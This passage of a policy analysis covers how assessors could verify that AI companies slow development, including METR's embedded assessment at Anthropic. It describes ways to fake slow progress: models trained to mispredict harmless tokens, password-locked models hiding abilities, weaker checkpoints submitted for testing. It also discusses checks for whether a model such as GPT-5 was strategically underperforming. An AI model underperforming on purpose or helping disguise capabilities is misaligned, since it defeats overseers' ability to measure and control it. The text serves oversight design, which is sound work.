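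At a fixed pretraining loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year. This was about 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. If the same share applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss could slow their progress by roughly half at most.

Ivanov is unsure that it applies to them, especially once a cap has made later training the only way to improve models. Kaplan's examples are another reason for caution. At nearly constant loss, OpenAI gained 22 points in about eleven months and Anthropic gained 10 in eight, both well above a rate of 6.9 points a year. Kaplan chose these cases to make a point, and they are on a different index, so they don't give a typical rate. But they come from the two companies whose restraint is in question. A company that shifted its researchers from pretraining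 to reinforcement learning might well exceed its historical rate there.

Larsen and colleagues think further reinforcement learning could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the cap.

They also worry about unused progress. Under a cap, researchers can keep discovering better ways to pretrain models, even if the company isn't yet allowed to use them in a large training run. The company could then catch up very quickly if the cap were lifted or if it broke the agreement. Someone could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Neither the loss nor the capability scores would change as these unused methods accumulated.

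Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, though they prefer others. They argue that most ways of slowing AI leave something unused that a company could exploit later. For example, an agreement that limits how much computing power goes to research would leave some spare. A cap would be harmful overall only if the later burst of progress did more harm than the time gained was worth. They would support the cap much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods and if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

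This seems a fair conclusion about pacing as a policy, since half the speed is still a real slowdown. But Ivanov's estimate is a reason to be strict about what an unchanged loss proves when we judge a company's restraint. An unchanged loss may show that a company has kept a promise about pretraining, but it can't support a claim that the company's AI has stopped improving.

### Making a loss look worse than it is

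Companies normally work to lower the loss, so OpenAI had little reason to make its old figures look bad, but a limit would give it a reason. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme trick in which a company could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test would make the loss infinite.

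Anyone would notice that, but a milder version might go unnoticed. Suppose the model's true loss is 0.76, and the company trains the model to give a probability of one in a million to some harmless kind of token that makes up 1% of the test. Each of these tokens then has a loss of about 13.8 instead of 0.76, and the average loss rises to 0.89. Judged by its loss, the company's best model is back near the level of GPT-4. The model could still do most useful work, and engineers could undo the change in private.

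An auditor could catch this version by looking at the loss on each token, because a few very bad predictions would stand out. Damage spread more evenly would be harder to spot. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training programs and data, and train the model further to recover whatever the company has hidden.

Some changes would be hard to classify even with full access. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, instead of predicting the next token. It might change how it divides text into tokens, or add data that makes the model worse at the test. As with a weak test setup, the company could have a sincere research reason for any of these choices, even if the choice makes it look slow.

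### Which tricks would fool both measures

Loss and capability scores fail for partly different reasons, so using them together makes some kinds of concealment harder:

| What a company might do | Reported loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Extend reinforcement learning on an old pretrained model | Unchanged | Rise |
| Run capability tests with poor tools or a small budget | Unchanged | Too low |
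| Train the model to mispredict a few harmless tokens | Too high | Little changed |
| Switch to longer tokens without correcting the figure | Too high | Little changed |
| Present a weaker checkpoint as its best | Too high | Too low |
| Save new training methods for later | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The two figures together are most useful when loss falls and scores stay flat. The company then has a better base model than before, and its rivals can ask why its models aren't doing better on tests. The tests may have saturated, or the company may not have finished the later training, but it may also have put too little effort into testing. OpenAI's record looked like the opposite for much of 2024 and 2025, with flat loss and rising scores. A company with that pattern is still advancing, whatever has happened to its pretraining.

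A steep fall in loss is good evidence against a company's claim that it has paused pretraining. The main innocent explanations are that the test text leaked into the training data or that the company trained more on similar text. An unchanged loss, like a flat test score, is weaker evidence of restraint because it can result from a real slowdown, a different research strategy or a deliberately bad measurement.

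Flat pretraining loss and flat capability scores together are stronger evidence of a slowdown than either alone, but only to the extent that a developer hiding its progress would have to falsify each one separately. It could make both look flat by presenting a weaker checkpoint, whose loss and scores would be fully consistent with each other.

A company could also try to password-lock its best model, so that it predicted text badly and failed tests unless the input contained the password. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to disguise the loss of their locked models, but they found that a little further training restored most of the hidden abilities. A tester who could train the model would therefore have a good chance of exposing the trick. The same training would reveal nothing if the company submitted a weaker checkpoint, because that checkpoint would have no hidden abilities to recover.

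## What assessors with inside access can add

A rival that sees only published scores can't tell a company that has slowed down from one that submits a weaker model for testing. An assessor inside the company can ask which other models exist, how they score and how much computing went into them. An assessment of this kind produced the claim, reported in the news in November 2026, that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

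### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's internal capabilities had begun to grow faster and how much of any speedup was due to AI itself.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to a passage of the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. But they worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa's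 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's internal capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

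METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

The scores of newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible than public scores alone do. Epoch AI's public index had shown no recent speedup as of August, and Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the old pace before and after it. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

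An inside measurement of this kind would also provide a baseline for detecting a later slowdown. If Anthropic now halved its pace, it would return to roughly its old speed, and only someone who had measured the speedup could recognize that it had slowed down.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup of its research from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that the public version understated the acceleration overall. "Less than two" was a fair description of 1.97, but it left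 readers with the wrong impression. A company could also give a misleading impression of its test scores without stating anything false.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

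### What the redactions leave a rival able to check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on what was missing. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvement in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI are also missing.

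A rival can still test Anthropic's released models and see whether they fit the trend METR describes. It can also compare METR's account with the losses and capability scores that Anthropic published in December for its internal models. But it can't run the internal benchmarks or test the unreleased models, and it has no way to check the 80% figure. For these it has to trust METR's judgment and the data Anthropic gave METR.

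Even a rival that fully trusts METR has reason to doubt its number, because another group of experts might have reached a different one from the same records. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team did not agree on everything.

When Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't supply the full report. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

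The redactions would weaken a finding of restraint more than they weaken a finding of acceleration. A company that calls for a slowdown has some reason to hide that it is speeding up, so Anthropic's agreement with METR is credible, although the company also had a reason to look fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If METR had reported that Anthropic was slowing down, the company would have benefited, and its rivals would have wanted to see the kind of evidence it removed.

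METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between improving capabilities and working on safety, which is especially relevant to pacing. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### The companies' own measures of research activity

Both Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how their research is going. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Wheatley's (2026) *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* reports that the company considers computing especially useful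 for a pacing agreement because it is among the most verifiable inputs to research.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) added a measure of results. It reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That figure is an average, and success rates differed widely by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

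Assessors could use these figures to detect falsely flat test scores. A company's researchers use the best model available, with good software and a generous budget, because their own projects would suffer otherwise. If the company gave testers a weaker checkpoint or too few tokens, its scores would stay flat while its agents completed more and more real work.

Something similar has already happened without any deceit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in the six months to May 2026, to 76%. In a partly overlapping six months, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points, because few of the benchmark's fair tasks were left unsolved. The internal figure is also imperfect, because another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

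Computing records can show when a slowdown covers only one model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the company restricted work on Astra in August. In the same reinforcement learning workloads that the company analyzed, computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2%. An inspector who saw only Astra's records could have mistaken this shift for a large overall slowdown.

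OpenAI also concludes that researchers find other uses for computing when new controls block one. It had a legitimate reason to let researchers do this, because the restriction was about the danger of one model and OpenAI had not promised to do less research.

### When the activity measures mislead

Researchers can be busier without making faster progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more computing power.

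Staff opinion is no easier to interpret. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was twice as fast. Cotra explains with a simple economic model how both figures could be right. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally in discovering better methods, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so making researchers 12 times faster speeds up discovery by a factor of about 3.5. If their speedup later fell from 12 to 6, discovery would slow by only 29%. Progress also comes from other sources, such as bigger training runs.

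METR had warned about such surveys before, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026). It found that a survey of staff offered little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

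OpenAI's completion rate can even fall while its agents improve, because researchers choose which tasks to give them. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of difficult coding tasks, and researchers give them equal numbers of each, for an overall rate of 52%. The agents then improve to 85% and 35%, and researchers trust them with more hard work, so four fifths of their tasks are now difficult coding. The overall rate drops to 45%. To see the improvement, a rival would need separate rates for each kind of task, or results from a fixed set of tasks that agents repeat.

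The measures can also make an honest company look guilty. If it trains new models more slowly while its staff learn to use the old ones better, its agents will complete more tasks and AI's share of the research will rise. The table compares several such cases, with activity measures taken from inside the company:

| What has happened | Capability scores | Activity measures | Has the company slowed? |
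|---|---|---|---|
| It submits a weaker checkpoint than its staff use | Flat | Agents complete more real work | No |
| It moves computing from a restricted model to others | Flat for the restricted model | Total computing unchanged | Not overall |
| It tries as hard as before, but its research fails | Flat | Computing and experiments unchanged | Only in results |
| It trains less, but staff use old models better | Flat or rising slowly | Agents complete more real work | Yes |
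| It moves computing to safety research | Flat | Total unchanged, but the split changes | Yes |

The first and fourth cases can look the same from the outside. An assessor could tell them apart by asking which model the agents run on and when the company trained it. To identify the last case, an assessor would need the breakdown of computing that METR had planned to check.

A company could also artificially lower these measures if they became evidence of restraint. It might have people approve steps that agents now take alone, which would reduce AI's recorded share of the work without slowing the work much. However, a company can't easily fake low use of its best tools without losing some of their benefit, so activity measures are a useful check on test scores as long as someone outside the company can inspect the underlying records.

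### When a low score would count

Inside access has already helped assessors judge whether test results are misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. But OpenAI had not promised to keep GPT-5's abilities low. A company that had would benefit from a low result, so its answers would need independent support.

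The tricks and accidents described so far suggest five conditions for treating a low score as good evidence of restraint:

1. **The assessor can test unreleased checkpoints.** The company should list every model above an agreed size or level of ability, including those it keeps for its own staff, and let the assessor choose among them. METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but didn't run those models, so it relied on tests that the company had carried out.

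2. **The developer doesn't choose the date.** Suppose a company upgrades its internal model every three months, by 3.5 index points each time. If it schedules one test just after an upgrade and the next just before another, it hides one upgrade, which is as large as the gap that six months at half speed would open. The trick works only once, but one comparison may be all that an agreement calls for. Tests at short notice would also leave less time to prepare a model that underperforms.

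3. **The assessor can fine-tune the model.** In the auditing experiments, further training did most to recover hidden abilities, and it would also help against ordinary lack of effort. The company could let the assessor train a copy on its own machines, so that the weights never left the building.

4. **Records connect the tested model to the company's training.** Otherwise the assessor might study an old checkpoint very thoroughly. The records should cover when the company trained each model, which earlier model it started from, and how much computing all its projects used.

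5. **Rivals may see the results.** They need at least the score, the test setup, the date of the checkpoint and a statement of what the company refused to provide.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a company performs 2 × 10²⁷ calculations in a year and can account for 95% of them. The missing 5% is 10²⁶ calculations. If McCandlish's figures are right, that was more than enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, so a small gap in the accounts could hide a large model. An assessor would also have to follow changes in training methods, which are harder to count and more secret, because METR found that faster growth in computing hadn't caused Anthropic's speedup.

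Assessors can much more easily use logs to determine whether a developer kept some narrow promises. To check Anthropic's 14-day promise, for example, an assessor would look up when training ended and which projects used the model during the next two weeks.

Meeting all five conditions would make it much harder to hide progress, so a flat score would again be strong evidence of a slower pace. It wouldn't show that the company slowed down on purpose. If the agreement limits what models can do, intent may not matter, because a company whose research has failed is also within the limit. If the agreement limits effort, the assessor needs computing and staffing records as well as the score.

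### From invitation to legal duty

Companies currently decide whom to admit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have workspace and company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

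In his second essay, Amodei proposes to turn such arrangements into law. He outlines five principles for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess the risks their models pose.
- They would have to test the models and accept audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would stop AI from taking over its own development completely.
- The law would also govern the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

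White says the speed limit is meant to keep humans involved in AI development. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps toward following this framework and hopes to formalize them over time. OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to publicly track how far they have automated their own research.

The details of these duties determine how much they would strengthen a low score as evidence. A duty to admit evaluators does little if the company can refuse them the best checkpoint, and a duty to run tests does little if the company picks the dates. Lawmakers could write the five conditions into the testing, auditing and evaluator requirements, and set penalties for withholding a model. Without such rules, an assessor can object to a company's refusal but can't overrule it.

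Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This is a good reason to begin with narrow promises about dates, computing and named tests, which an assessor can check before scientists agree on how to measure the danger of losing control of AI.

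### Secrets, dependence and antitrust law

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. If that is right, complete openness could defeat the purpose of pacing, because rivals could learn how to go faster from the evidence that one company had slowed down. But they would learn far less from a score and the date of a checkpoint than from a description of research bottlenecks. Anthropic published losses and capability scores for three internal models a month after METR's assessment, so it can evidently make some figures about unreleased models public.

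For the rest, a second team of assessors could examine the full evidence in confidence and report whether it agreed with the first. That would partly address the concern that the evidence has other plausible interpretations, without revealing any methods to rivals. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legislature can compel disclosure, but it would then have to protect the secrets.

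Assessors may also be lenient with a company that can deny them access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but an embedded evaluator still needs the company's permission to enter.

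So far METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic in its comments on the company's risk reports. The terms of its reviews have also improved. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report, although it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For the November assessment, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose that redactions had occurred. A legal right of access would protect an assessor better than a company's goodwill does, especially if a regulator chose the assessor and the company couldn't dismiss it.

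Under antitrust law, competitors that exchange details of unreleased products and agree to improve them more slowly may look like a cartel. An independent assessor reduces their need to share information directly, since each company can give its records to the assessor, who publishes only the agreed results. But this doesn't by itself make an agreement to slow down lawful. If legislation set the limits, as Amodei proposes, each company would be obeying a statute instead of a private agreement with its rivals.

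### Developers abroad who admit no one

A law in one country can't place evaluators in another country's companies. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. But a hotline wouldn't let either country inspect the other's training runs.

Outsiders can still learn a lot about foreign models whose weights are public. They can test and fine-tune these models whenever they like without asking permission, which METR could not do with Anthropic's unreleased models. But a low score for a released model wouldn't rule out a better private one, whether the developer is foreign or domestic.

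Companies that want to slow down could respond by using only part of their lead. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot took a little over four months to catch up with GPT-5.4. A six-week delay would use up about a third of such a lead, and repeated delays could use up the rest if the foreign developer kept its pace. Regular tests of foreign releases would show the lead shrinking, but the true lead might be smaller than the tests suggested.
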